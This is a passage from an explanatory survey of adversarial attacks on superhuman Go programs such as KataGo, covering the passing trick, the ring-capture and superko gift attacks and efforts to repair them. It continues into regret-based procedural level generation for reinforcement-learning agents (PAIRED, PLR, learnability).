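The adversary's network started with random weights. This encouraged unusual ways of winning, whereas a copy of KataGo might simply have become a slightly better Go player. But a random player loses almost every game against a strong one, so it gets little useful feedback. It helped that the adversary, like KataGo, also learned to predict details such as who would own each point of the board, which it could do even from lost games. It also helped that the adversary trained against increasingly strong victims.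 KataGo's developers publish networks from its whole training history, so Wang and colleagues could start with an early one and switch to a later one whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. For one adversary, they then increased the amount of search KataGo used.

### Winning by passing

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who controls more of the board wins.

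When people finish a game, they agree which stones are "dead", meaning the opponent could capture them if play went on, and remove them before counting. Programs usually play under rules that score the board automatically. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules that Wang and colleagues used, players get a point for each of their stones and for each empty intersection in an area that borders only their own stones. A stray enemy stone inside an area can therefore cancel the points for its empty intersections. The version used in the experiments removed such stones only where the surrounding group was certain to be safe.

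The first adversary secured a small corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo could have captured them. KataGo passed without capturing them, and the adversary then passed too, which ended the game.

Suppose each side has 60 stones on the board, and the adversary, playing Black, has 20 empty points in its corner. The other 221 empty points border stones of both colours, so they count for neither side. The adversary scores 80 points. KataGo scores 66.5, including a komi of 6.5, and loses a game it could easily have won by playing on.

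This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search, which is about as strong as one of Europe's top 100 players. Training the adversary took 20.4 days of computing on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. But the trick worked only when KataGo searched very little. When KataGo used eight visits per move, the adversary won 88% of games if it simulated KataGo's search exactly, and 15% if it used the prediction that needed less computing. This is to be expected of such a shallow mistake, because a search that tries two passes in a row reaches the end of the game, where KataGo has lost under the rules.

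Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves outside completely safe territory. The patched version was about as strong as before, winning 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

### Capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues then repeated the whole attack against the patched KataGo, and the new adversary found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a closed ring, typically around some of the adversary's own stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it. KataGo could usually save the group by connecting it to safe stones or capturing some of the surrounding stones, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The adversary captures the whole ring at once, and KataGo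 can't recover from the loss.

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists sample games. In those against KataGo without search, the winning margins range from 106.5 to 137.5 points on a board with 361 intersections. The win rates below are for an adversary that used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
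| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The results against the original program show that the patch did not cause the weakness. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

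More search did help KataGo. The last two rows rest on only 50 games each, so the adversary's true win rate against KataGo at ten million visits could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%, but even the top of that range is well below 97.3%. The adversary itself did best with 128 to 600 visits. It won by steering games toward particular positions, and didn't need to search further ahead than KataGo.

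Finding the ring attack took much more computing than finding the passing trick. The adversary needed about 2,223 days on one graphics processor, roughly 14% of what KataGo's training had used and over 100 times as much as the first adversary. This was partly because its curriculum continued to victims with as many as 131,072 visits per move. Wang and colleagues also tried several simple scripted attacks. One of them, playing White, won almost half its games against the original KataGo, but none worked well against the patched version.

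### KataGo's estimates during the attack

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. In some games it swung back and forth several times first. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

Even a large amount of search was not enough, partly because the network often misjudged every position up to the last move before the capture. The search had to follow the attack almost to its end to detect the danger.

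It also shows why self-play was unlikely to expose this weakness. To carry out the attack, a copy of KataGo would have had to play toward positions in which its own network gave it less than a 1% chance of winning. The adversary started without such estimates and learned the value of these positions from games it won against KataGo.

The adversaries' results against older networks suggest that self-play changed KataGo's weaknesses over time. The final adversary also worked well against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a much earlier one. An adversary that could beat the much earlier network did poorly against both later ones. This second result is some evidence that self-play removes weaknesses, since an attack that once worked had stopped working, but the later networks shared a weakness that most of KataGo's training had not removed.

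### A person learns the attack

Wang and colleagues also tested the ring adversary against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary was using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so its predictions were often wrong.

A person could adapt better than the adversary program. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the paper and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without computer help. *Human games*, another page on the project's website, reports that he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the online Go server KGS. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He beat both KataGo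 and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits per move.

In one game, Pelrine gave JBXKata005 a nine-stone handicap, which let it start with nine stones on the board, and still won. A top professional with that advantage would beat any opponent, human or computer, virtually every time. Others have since used the attack successfully against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

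The human wins show that the adversary had found a general plan that a person could understand, remember and use against programs with different networks, not just a memorised sequence of moves that confused one network. The wins are also stronger evidence of a shared weakness than the adversary's own results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, because Pelrine could change his moves when a program did something unexpected.

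### Why the adversary isn't a better player

The adversary plays Go poorly even though it wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo. On the Elo scale, that win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, which would normally put the adversary far above every human. But Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat the ring adversary twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, and the passing adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time.

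The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo would easily beat a novice, yet a novice can beat the adversary. The adversary's wins must therefore depend on something particular to KataGo rather than on greater overall strength. It plays moves that a novice can punish but KataGo can't.

Wang and colleagues decided to call a method an attack only if they found such a cycle. Otherwise, training a better version of KataGo or giving an ordinary program more time to search would count as an attack. Those methods would show that KataGo wasn't perfect, but they wouldn't identify a blind spot.

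The test against a novice was flawed because the adversary predicted Wang's moves as if he were KataGo playing with a single visit. A better model of him might have helped, but Wang and colleagues doubt that the adversary would have won, given how badly it did against some of KataGo's earlier networks. They also let the public play the ring adversary on KGS for a month. Other novices beat it there, though it continued to beat strong programs.

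The ring adversary is the kind of low-ranked strategy that does not fit the spinning-top model, and a training pool of only strong players would not include it.

### How much the attack depended on access

Unlike a typical human opponent, the adversary could give KataGo's network any position and see its move probabilities, both in training and during a game. It could also practise against a victim that never changed. This arguably makes the attack unrealistic, since a real opponent usually can't see the other player's move probabilities.

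However, the adversary could not read or change the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program, including every user of an open-source program like KataGo, can get the same information the adversary had. Pelrine needed no access at all once he had seen the games. His wins over Leela Zero suggest that an attacker could develop a method on a public program and then use it on a private one.

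Access seems to have mattered much more for finding the weakness than for using it. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Years of ordinary use by strong players were therefore poor evidence that KataGo had no such faults. A more important limitation is that the KataGo network under attack was frozen, so it could not adapt. When KataGo's developers later added ring positions to its training, this adversary became much less effective, but some versions of the attack did not.

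Wang and colleagues' adversaries could only place their own stones or pass, so we learn more from their attacks than from attacks with more power over the game. Lan and colleagues (2022) found that they could make KataGo play badly by adding two chosen moves to a position, when KataGo used fewer than 50 visits. But the altered record implied that KataGo itself had just chosen a poor move, and an opponent who could choose KataGo's moves could win by making it resign.

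### Whether the passing trick is fair

Many Go players would say KataGo had really won the games it lost by passing. The adversary's scattered stones were dead, and a human opponent would have agreed to remove them. Perhaps KataGo passed because its developers had taught it to behave like a polite human player.

KataGo has optional settings that make it pass this way, but Wang and colleagues had switched them off. KataGo's network also receives the scoring rules as part of its input, and it had trained under the rules of the match, so it lost by the standard it was supposed to be playing to.

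Even so, only a minority of the network's training used these rules. KataGo's training varies the rules from game to game, and its main developer estimated that this combination made up a few per cent of the data, or perhaps 10% or 20% counting rule sets that differ only in details irrelevant to the passing trick, such as whether players may capture their own stones. No other combination was more common. The passing trick is thus good evidence that KataGo's policy was unreliable under one of the rule sets it trained on, though it does little to show that KataGo misunderstood which stones were alive.

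None of this affects the ring attack. Wang and colleagues checked that the second adversary never won by the passing trick. It wins by capturing a very large group, which would decide the game under human scoring too.

### Whether every program must have such holes

Perfect play in Go is far beyond any computer, so KataGo must make mistakes somewhere. Wang and colleagues accept this, and they would not have needed an experiment to show only that KataGo fails to recognise some losing positions.

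The researchers didn't know beforehand how hard such a weakness would be to find and use. A search that used much less computing than KataGo's training found a plan that a person can carry out by hand. It could have been much harder, because self-play should already have dealt with the easiest weaknesses. A remaining one might have required calculations hundreds of moves deep, or as much computing as KataGo's whole training. KataGo's limited ability to calculate doesn't explain the mistake very well, because human players would avoid it and the opponent that exploits it looks less far ahead than KataGo does.

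If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the adversary's 97.3% win rate puts KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits at about 0.95 or more, close to the maximum of 1. The weakness is less serious in practice because few opponents could use 2,223 days of processor time to look for it. But once one opponent has found it, everyone else can copy the attack.

A similar program failed in the same way as KataGo. Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter against their own version of AlphaZero, and it won 90% of games when AlphaZero didn't search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that this AlphaZero at 800 visits was at least as good as a top-200 professional, and possibly superhuman. KataGo, which they attacked, was clearly superhuman. But both experiments used Go, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable, so the attacks don't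 establish how common such weaknesses are in other games.

### Shin Jin-seo's two wins

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, lost the first game of a three-game match against KataGo and won the next two. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat KataGo. Pelrine had already beaten it several times, so this is true only of official matches.

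Shin started each game with two stones on the board. Lantz values this handicap at 18 or 19 points and reports that FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals who receive it. Shin also had much more time. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, he had five hours and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

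In the second game, Shin chose a long, well-known opening sequence that settled a large part of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo recovered ground in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he had thought he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points. He won the third game by 11.5 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on Korean coverage, describes it as a game without fierce fighting, in which he followed his plan to avoid battles and secure territory.

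According to the same report, Shin started the third game with an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning. If that percentage came from a Go program, as is usual, it applies to a game between two players of the program's strength. KataGo had already won the first game despite the same handicap. Measured against that lead, it made up 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third. Shin may have given up some of those points for safety because he was ahead. But the margins give no reason to think that he would have won without the handicap.

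Press accounts of the match describe sound openings, careful territorial play and an accurate endgame, and mention no ring-shaped group, passing trick or other known blind spot. They don't analyse every move, so KataGo may still have misjudged some less familiar shape. On this evidence, the match measured playing strength, and it suggests that the best human player can sometimes hold on to a two-stone lead against KataGo when he has far more time to think. Pelrine, a weaker player than Shin, won after giving a version of KataGo nine stones, because he knew what kind of position it would misjudge.

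## Attempts to repair the Go programs, and what they show about the cause

Each attempt to remove the ring weakness also tests an explanation for it. If KataGo misjudges rings because it has trained on too few of them, adding more to its training games should help. If the design of its network causes the errors, a different design should do better.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) ran most of these tests in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, using Wang and colleagues' method of attack. They thought Go should be a favourable case because the programs are far stronger than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a strong player can easily teach a novice how to stop the ring attack. They wanted a program that doesn't lose through mistakes a person would easily avoid, and that can't be beaten by an attacker with only a little training.

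### How a ring could mislead the network

Wu suspects that KataGo miscounts the liberties of a ring of stones, the empty points next to it, partly because it used a convolutional network. Each layer of such a network updates its information about a point on the board from nearby points, so information takes many layers to cross the board. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu describes how such a network could count a group's liberties. Each part of the group adds its own liberties to the count from one neighbour and passes the total to the next. For example, if a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a count of 3 from the east, it passes 4 to the west.

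Counting liberties along a group works when the group has ends where the counting stops, but a ring has none. Suppose a ring has eight liberties. The count is 8 after one lap, 16 after two and 24 after three. A program that counts 24 liberties will play elsewhere, even though the opponent needs only eight moves to capture the group.

Wu, posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, adds that even when this kind of counting fails in theory, the group often survives. Large rings are also rare, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder method that also works on them.

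Rings also break a common rule about eyes, the enclosed empty spaces within a group. A group with two real eyes is safe from capture. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives the usual test, which is that a one-point eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a ring, an eye that fails this test can still be real, because the stones on either side of it also connect around the rest of the ring. People misjudge these eyes too, but usually learn the exception quickly once someone explains it.

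Wu's evidence is that KataGo solves similar problems when there is no large ring and consistently fails when there is one. This shows which feature of the position causes the failures, but it doesn't prove that the network counts liberties in this way, because some other faulty method could fail on the same positions.

### Adding rings to the training games

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using hand-written ring positions to start 0.08% of its self-play games. They added more positions as online players found other kinds of ring, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo's public training page lists about 106 million games since November 2020, or roughly 350,000 a week, so 0.08% is about 280 games a week.

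The original attack soon stopped working. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the network from May 2023 won 1,882 of 2,000 games against the original attacker without using search. But researchers could also train the attacker further against the repaired network. The table gives the results of this and later attacks. The last column includes the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from.

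| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Won by the attacker | Attacker's training in GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 |
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 3,378 |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 4,476 |
| December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 4,476 |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 1,865 |
| May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 3,671 |
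| May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 3,671 |

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks on the December network to its training. Three months later, the new network still lost most of its games against another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring.

The added positions corrected many mistakes. Wu says in the interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. The network could therefore learn to judge them, so lack of data was at least part of the problem.

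The remaining mistakes are hard to find in advance because rings vary in many ways. The ring and the groups around it can have different numbers of liberties and different eye sizes. Three or four groups may be trying to capture one another at once, and the result may depend on a ko, a fight in which the players keep recapturing single stones. Each of these features multiplies the number of cases, and Wu expects that the network will always misjudge some combination of them.

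It's also possible that KataGo needed more training. When it learned problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, most of its new games started from that one problem. A few tenths of a percent of games is very little to cover all possible rings, so we can't tell from this repair whether the network generalises poorly or has still trained on too few examples.

### The gift attack

One attacker found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. In this "gift attack", KataGo gives the attacker two stones for no good reason, and a rule then prevents KataGo from taking one back. *Beyond the Board* (2024) and *Adversarial policies in Go* describe the attack.

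The rule is called superko. It forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, which stops games from repeating for ever. For a simplified example, take three points in a row, with a KataGo stone in the middle and the outer two points empty:

1. KataGo adds a stone on the left, making a pair.
2. The attacker plays on the right and captures both stones.
3. KataGo wants to capture the attacker's stone by playing in the middle again. This would leave one KataGo stone in the middle and the outer points empty, exactly as before, so superko forbids it.

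KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the attacker uses its next turn to secure the area. The attacker arranges the position so that securing the area rescues a large group that had been effectively captured. The gift would be pointless even without superko, because recapturing the stone would only return KataGo to where it started.

The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, although Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more, as one would expect of a mistake that takes only two or three moves to play out.

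KataGo had trained with superko, and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids, so it had the information it needed. Wu found that the network's raw predictions for these positions didn't change when the superko rule did. The same shape occurs fairly often in ordinary games, where it is usually harmless because the moves come in a different order. Wu's best guess is that the network learned that the shape is safe and failed to learn the rare exception.

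The gift attack is a useful comparison for the ring attack because rings are rare, whereas the gift shape is fairly common and only the cases where superko matters are rare. Training on more games with the gift shape wouldn't help much unless superko decided the result in some of them.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had added examples of only a few attacks, so perhaps the network needed to face more of them. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a defender and an attacker in turn. The defender started as the 2022 KataGo network and the attacker as the original ring attacker. Each round had two stages:

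1. The defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped improving.
2. The attacker trained against a frozen copy of the new defender, until it won most games or used up its computing budget.

The defender played whole games against the attacker, so nobody had to choose ring positions by hand. It also faced attacks far more often than KataGo did in its official training.

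With 256 visits per move, each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training against, but its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the attacker was a weak player. Later defenders also kept beating the earlier attackers, so the defender wasn't cycling through strategies as the rock-paper-scissors program did. Its store of training games was large enough to include games from all the earlier rounds.

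Even so, the ninth and last attacker won 59% of its games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine attackers used rings, but the rings differed in size, position and especially the attacker's stones inside them. These differences are subtle to a person and hardly affect how difficult the defence is, but learning to handle one variation didn't reliably help the network with the next.

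Tseng and colleagues also tested the final defender against an attacker from outside this sequence. They took an early version of the original attacker that hadn't yet learned to use rings and trained it against the final defender. It learned a ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits. Its training took 1,401 GPU-days, less than 5% of the computing that went into the defender. But when the defender used 4,096 visits, this attacker won only 4% of games, and further training brought little improvement.

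The defender also became weaker at ordinary Go. It lost 66% of games to the 2022 network it started from, with 4,096 visits each. KataGo's developers have reason to keep the share of ring games small, since most people use the program for ordinary positions.

This suggests that a handful of extra attackers would not be enough. It is weaker evidence about what hundreds of very different attackers could do, because each of the nine developed from the previous one and all of them used rings. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection might work, but producing it would be difficult because training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

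### A network without convolutions

The programs known to be vulnerable to the ring attack probably all used convolutional networks, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network first developed for images. Each of its layers can carry information directly between any two parts of the board, so a count doesn't have to pass from neighbour to neighbour.

The program learned entirely from self-play. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

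The transformer-based program was still vulnerable. After further training against it, the ring attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which loses to amateurs and had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11.

The weakness therefore doesn't require convolutions, though they may make it worse. KataGo's network wasn't purely local, because one of Wu's first changes to the AlphaZero design let a single layer combine information from the whole board.

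The transformer was trained for 563 GPU-days, compared with 21,681 for the 2022 KataGo network, and Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer might not have the weakness. Adapting the attacker took about 409 GPU-days, nearly three-quarters as much compute as training the transformer, on top of the 2,223 already used for the original attacker. The result is better evidence about convolutions than about how much compute it would take to beat a fully trained transformer.

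### A mixed network trained on human games

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, than from a purely convolutional network of ten blocks. Both networks learned from the same million games by strong human players. (This Wu is not KataGo's developer.)

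The test used 24 published games between the ring attacker and KataGo. Ju and colleagues started new games from positions where the ring was already on the board and played each position 30 times. The attacker beat the convolutional network in 70.4% of games and ResTNet in 23.9%.

Each network also predicted who would end up owning the ring, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. Always predicting 0, which favours neither player, would give an error of 1. The convolutional network was therefore often confidently wrong. ResTNet was much better, but on average still no better than always predicting 0.

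The improvement may not survive a new attack, because Ju and colleagues used an attacker that had trained against KataGo and didn't retrain it against ResTNet. KataGo's repaired networks also did well against the original attacker, but lost to attackers that had trained against them.

The convolutional network's failure may be more informative about the cause. It learned from human games and never played against itself, yet it misjudged rings badly. Self-play therefore can't be necessary for the weakness. Rings are also rare in professional games, so a shortage of examples could explain both this failure and that of the self-play programs.

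### KataGo's own transformers

KataGo has since switched to transformers itself. Its developers released the first version to support them on 29 July 2026, and announced on 25 August that self-play would soon switch to the new networks. In September, they reported that the transformers were probably weaker than they should be because of training problems, which they were trying to fix.

There appears to be no published test of these networks on ring positions, and KataGo's update notes don't mention one. AI Sensei, an online service that analyses Go games, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights since it adopted KataGo's strongest transformer. That is encouraging, but complicated fights in ordinary games rarely involve large rings, and the players aren't trying to make the program fail.

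These networks would test the transformer design better than the one Tseng and colleagues trained, because KataGo's training run is much larger. But that run also includes hand-picked ring positions, so if the new networks judge rings well, researchers would need to compare them with a convolutional network trained on the same games before crediting the design. They would also need to train a new attacker, since success against old attackers has so far been a poor guide to success against new ones.

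### How much harder the attacks have become

The repairs made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searches for longer. Before the repairs, the original attacker won 82% of games even when KataGo used a million visits per move. The attacker trained against the December 2023 network won only 27% at 65,536 visits. Training this attacker took about twice as much computing as training the original, and training the ninth attacker in the nine-round experiment took more than three times as much. *Beyond the Board* also concludes that finding a new attack takes more computing than it did against the unrepaired program.

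Defending against a known attack takes comparatively few resources, which helps developers who can collect the attacks people find and retrain their program quickly. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could keep learning while in use, so that an attacker would no longer have a fixed victim to practise against.

The total computing needed for an attack has gone up, but anyone who already has an old attacking program can update it with much less. The program that beat the May 2024 network started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network, and needed only about 293 more GPU-days of training. That is less than 1% of the computing used to train KataGo's network at the time.

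People can also carry out several of the new attacks by hand. Tseng and colleagues report that an amateur can find the correct defence virtually every time, so KataGo still fails their test of not making mistakes that a person would easily avoid.

### Which explanation fits best

Wu attributes the weakness to two causes: rings are rare in the training games, and the network fails to apply what it learns from ordinary groups to rings. Most of the results fit this explanation. Adding rings to the training games corrected most of the known mistakes, new variations caused new mistakes, and a network trained on human games had the same problem. The transformer result is evidence against Wu's original view that convolutions were partly responsible, but the transformer also learned from games in which rings were presumably rare.

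Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, partly by elimination, since the transformer had failed too. A program that always plays an equally strong opponent that judges positions the same way may face little pressure to explore, and may settle on a way of judging groups that works only against itself. This could explain why rings are so rare in KataGo's games, since neither copy has learned to attack with them. It doesn't explain why the nine-round defender, which did face an opponent that attacked with rings, kept failing on new variations, or why the network that learned from human games was vulnerable too.

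Tseng and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the fault could lie with deep learning in general. Wu says something similar in the Go Magic interview, where he notes that people often understand the idea after a few examples, while neural networks seem to need examples of nearly every variation. All the results are compatible with this view, partly because it makes so few predictions. We can't use it to work out how many examples would be enough, or whether some other design would need fewer.

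These explanations can all be partly right. Playing only against a copy of itself may keep rings out of the network's training games, and poor generalisation may then leave it unable to judge the rings it does meet. But the explanations suggest different remedies. If the main problem is the opponent, training against a varied population might find the ring attack and remove the weakness without human help. If the main problem is generalisation, the network would still be vulnerable to attacks that even a varied population didn't find.

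An experiment on an 11×11 board could distinguish between these possibilities at moderate cost. Researchers would sort rings into types, such as by size and by the stones inside, and keep some types out of training. One program would play only itself but start many of its games from positions containing the other types. A second would train against a varied population and start every game from the empty board. A third, for comparison, would train by ordinary self-play. All three would use the same network design and the same amount of computing. Researchers would then test each program on the withheld types and against a newly trained attacker.

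If the second program met rings in its own games and learned to handle them, the likely cause would be the lack of varied opponents. If only the first program succeeded, including on the withheld types, the main problem would be a shortage of examples. If the first program mastered the rings it had practised but failed on the withheld types, researchers could train a network without self-play, using a large set of rings labelled with the correct results. If that network also failed on the withheld types, the problem would be how it generalises rather than how self-play chooses its games.

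## Automatically generated levels and the goals agents learn from them

Many video games and robot simulations have no opponent to produce new situations. The difficulty comes from the level, the arrangement of walls, enemies and goals that the agent has to get through. Developers who want varied training data therefore need varied levels, and they usually write a program to generate them, a method called procedural generation.

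CoinRun is a simple platform game that builds each level from a number called a seed, so it can supply as many different levels as a developer wants (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The agent's character starts on the far left, and a coin lies on the far right. Touching an obstacle in between ends the level, and the agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin.

Training on levels drawn at random from a fixed generator is called domain randomization. The agent's play does not affect which levels it gets, though it does affect which parts of them it reaches. Random levels rarely have much structure. If a program scatters walls over a grid at random, the agent can usually walk almost straight to the goal, and a maze with long corridors almost never appears. Some random levels are also impossible to finish.

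### Choosing levels by regret

Researchers have tried to improve on random levels by choosing levels that suit the agent's current abilities, an approach called unsupervised environment design. The training data then depend on the agent, as in self-play. The difficult part is deciding what makes a level worth choosing.

Suppose an agent has to find a goal in a grid. It scores 0 if it fails and up to 1 if it succeeds, with more for arriving sooner. In this invented example there are three levels:

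| Level | Best attainable score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Maze | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Goal sealed behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a generator can choose among three levels: one the agent has already mastered, a maze it can still improve on, and one whose goal is sealed off. If the generator chooses at random, two-thirds of the training takes place on levels where the agent has nothing to learn. Choosing the level with the agent's lowest score is no better, because that always selects the sealed goal. Regret is the gap between the best attainable score and the agent's score. It is zero in the mastered level because the agent already gets the best score, and zero in the sealed level because no agent can reach the goal. A generator that selects for high regret therefore picks the maze. Once the agent scores 0.75 there, the regret falls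 to 0.05 and a harder level becomes the better choice.

Choosing levels by regret also tends to put easier levels first. If the best attainable score in a long maze is 0.5, its regret can't exceed 0.5, so a shorter maze with a higher attainable score comes first if the agent fails in both.

### PAIRED and its three agents

The best attainable score is usually unknown. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimated it with a second player. Their method, PAIRED, trains three agents together. The protagonist is the agent that the developers want to use, the antagonist is another player of the same game, and the adversary designs the levels. In the maze experiments, a round of training went as follows:

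1. The adversary built a level on a grid of 13 by 13 squares. It placed the player's starting point, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks of wall.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each played the level several times.
3. The program estimated the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The adversary and the antagonist received this regret as their reward, and the protagonist received its negative. All three then updated their policies.

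If θ is the level, *U* is the score, and τ<sup>A</sup> and τ<sup>P</sup> are the antagonist's and protagonist's attempts, the estimate is

$$\text{regret}(\theta)\approx\max_{\tau^A}U_\theta(\tau^A)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\big[U_\theta(\tau^P)\big]$$

The adversary gains most from a level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, and it gains nothing from an impossible level, because both players score 0. In some versions of the experiment, the two players trained on their ordinary scores, and only the adversary trained on regret.

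Dennis and colleagues prove what happens if training reaches a Nash equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist, acting as a team, play a best response to the protagonist. The protagonist then has a minimax-regret policy:

$$\pi^P\in\arg\min_{\pi}\max_{\theta}\ \text{regret}(\pi,\theta)$$

A minimax regret policy has the smallest possible regret in its worst level. Dennis and colleagues show how this differs from a good average with an example of five levels. One policy scores 75 in every level. Five others each score 100 in four levels and 0 in the other, and each fails in a different level. Training for the average favours one of those five, which average 80, but their worst regret is 100, while the first policy's is 25.

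A second theorem concerns games in which every result is clearly a success or a failure. If some policy succeeds in every solvable level, a minimax-regret policy does too. The theorem applies only if the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the differences among successes or among failures. Otherwise, a minimax-regret policy might accept failure in one level to avoid being slow in another. The maze experiments don't meet this condition, because a success earns 0.1 to 1 point and a failure earns 0.

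These guarantees, like those for self-play, apply only at equilibrium, which three neural networks training together may not reach. They also cover only levels that the adversary can build.

Dennis and colleagues tested their agents on two long, hand-made mazes that the agents hadn't seen, with 50 attempts per method in each. PAIRED's agents did best but still failed most of the time, solving one maze in 40% of attempts and the other in 18%. Agents trained against an adversary that minimised their score solved the first maze in 10% of attempts and never solved the second. Agents trained on random levels solved neither.

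Later methods mostly dropped the trained adversary. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) draws random levels, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them, much as regret-guided search control does with board positions. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels, so it can turn easier levels into harder ones. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that PAIRED can match these methods with a few changes, such as rewarding its agents for acting less predictably.

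### What the regret estimates measure

PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the agent's own games. One common estimate is the highest score the agent has ever had in a level minus the agent's value estimate. Another is the average amount by which the agent did better than its value estimate, counting cases where it did worse as zero.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested these estimates in a simulated robot-navigation task. They used an agent trained with PLR and 2,500 random levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. The first estimate did not correlate with how much the agent could still learn from a level, and correlated slightly with how often it already succeeded. The second correlated weakly with how much the agent could learn, but was so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the agent had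 mastered. Much of the training was therefore spent on levels from which the agent could learn little.

Rutherford and colleagues measured how much an agent could learn from a level by its learnability, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate on that level. Learnability is 0.25 if the agent solves the level half the time, 0.09 if it solves it nine times in ten, and 0 if it always succeeds or always fails. Their method tests the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest learnability, and trains it on a mix of these and new random levels.

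The comparison used 10,000 random, solvable levels and measured each agent's success on the levels where it did worst. This is a stricter test than an average or a few hand-made mazes, but it doesn't cover situations that the random level generator can't produce. In single-robot navigation, the methods had similar averages over all the levels, but agents trained on learnability did better on their worst ones.

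Rutherford and colleagues criticise the estimates of regret, not regret itself. In the same task, they also trained an agent only on solvable levels, chosen using a close substitute for true regret, and it did as well as the agent trained on learnability. The substitute did poorly when impossible levels were included, because it didn't distinguish them from hard but solvable ones.

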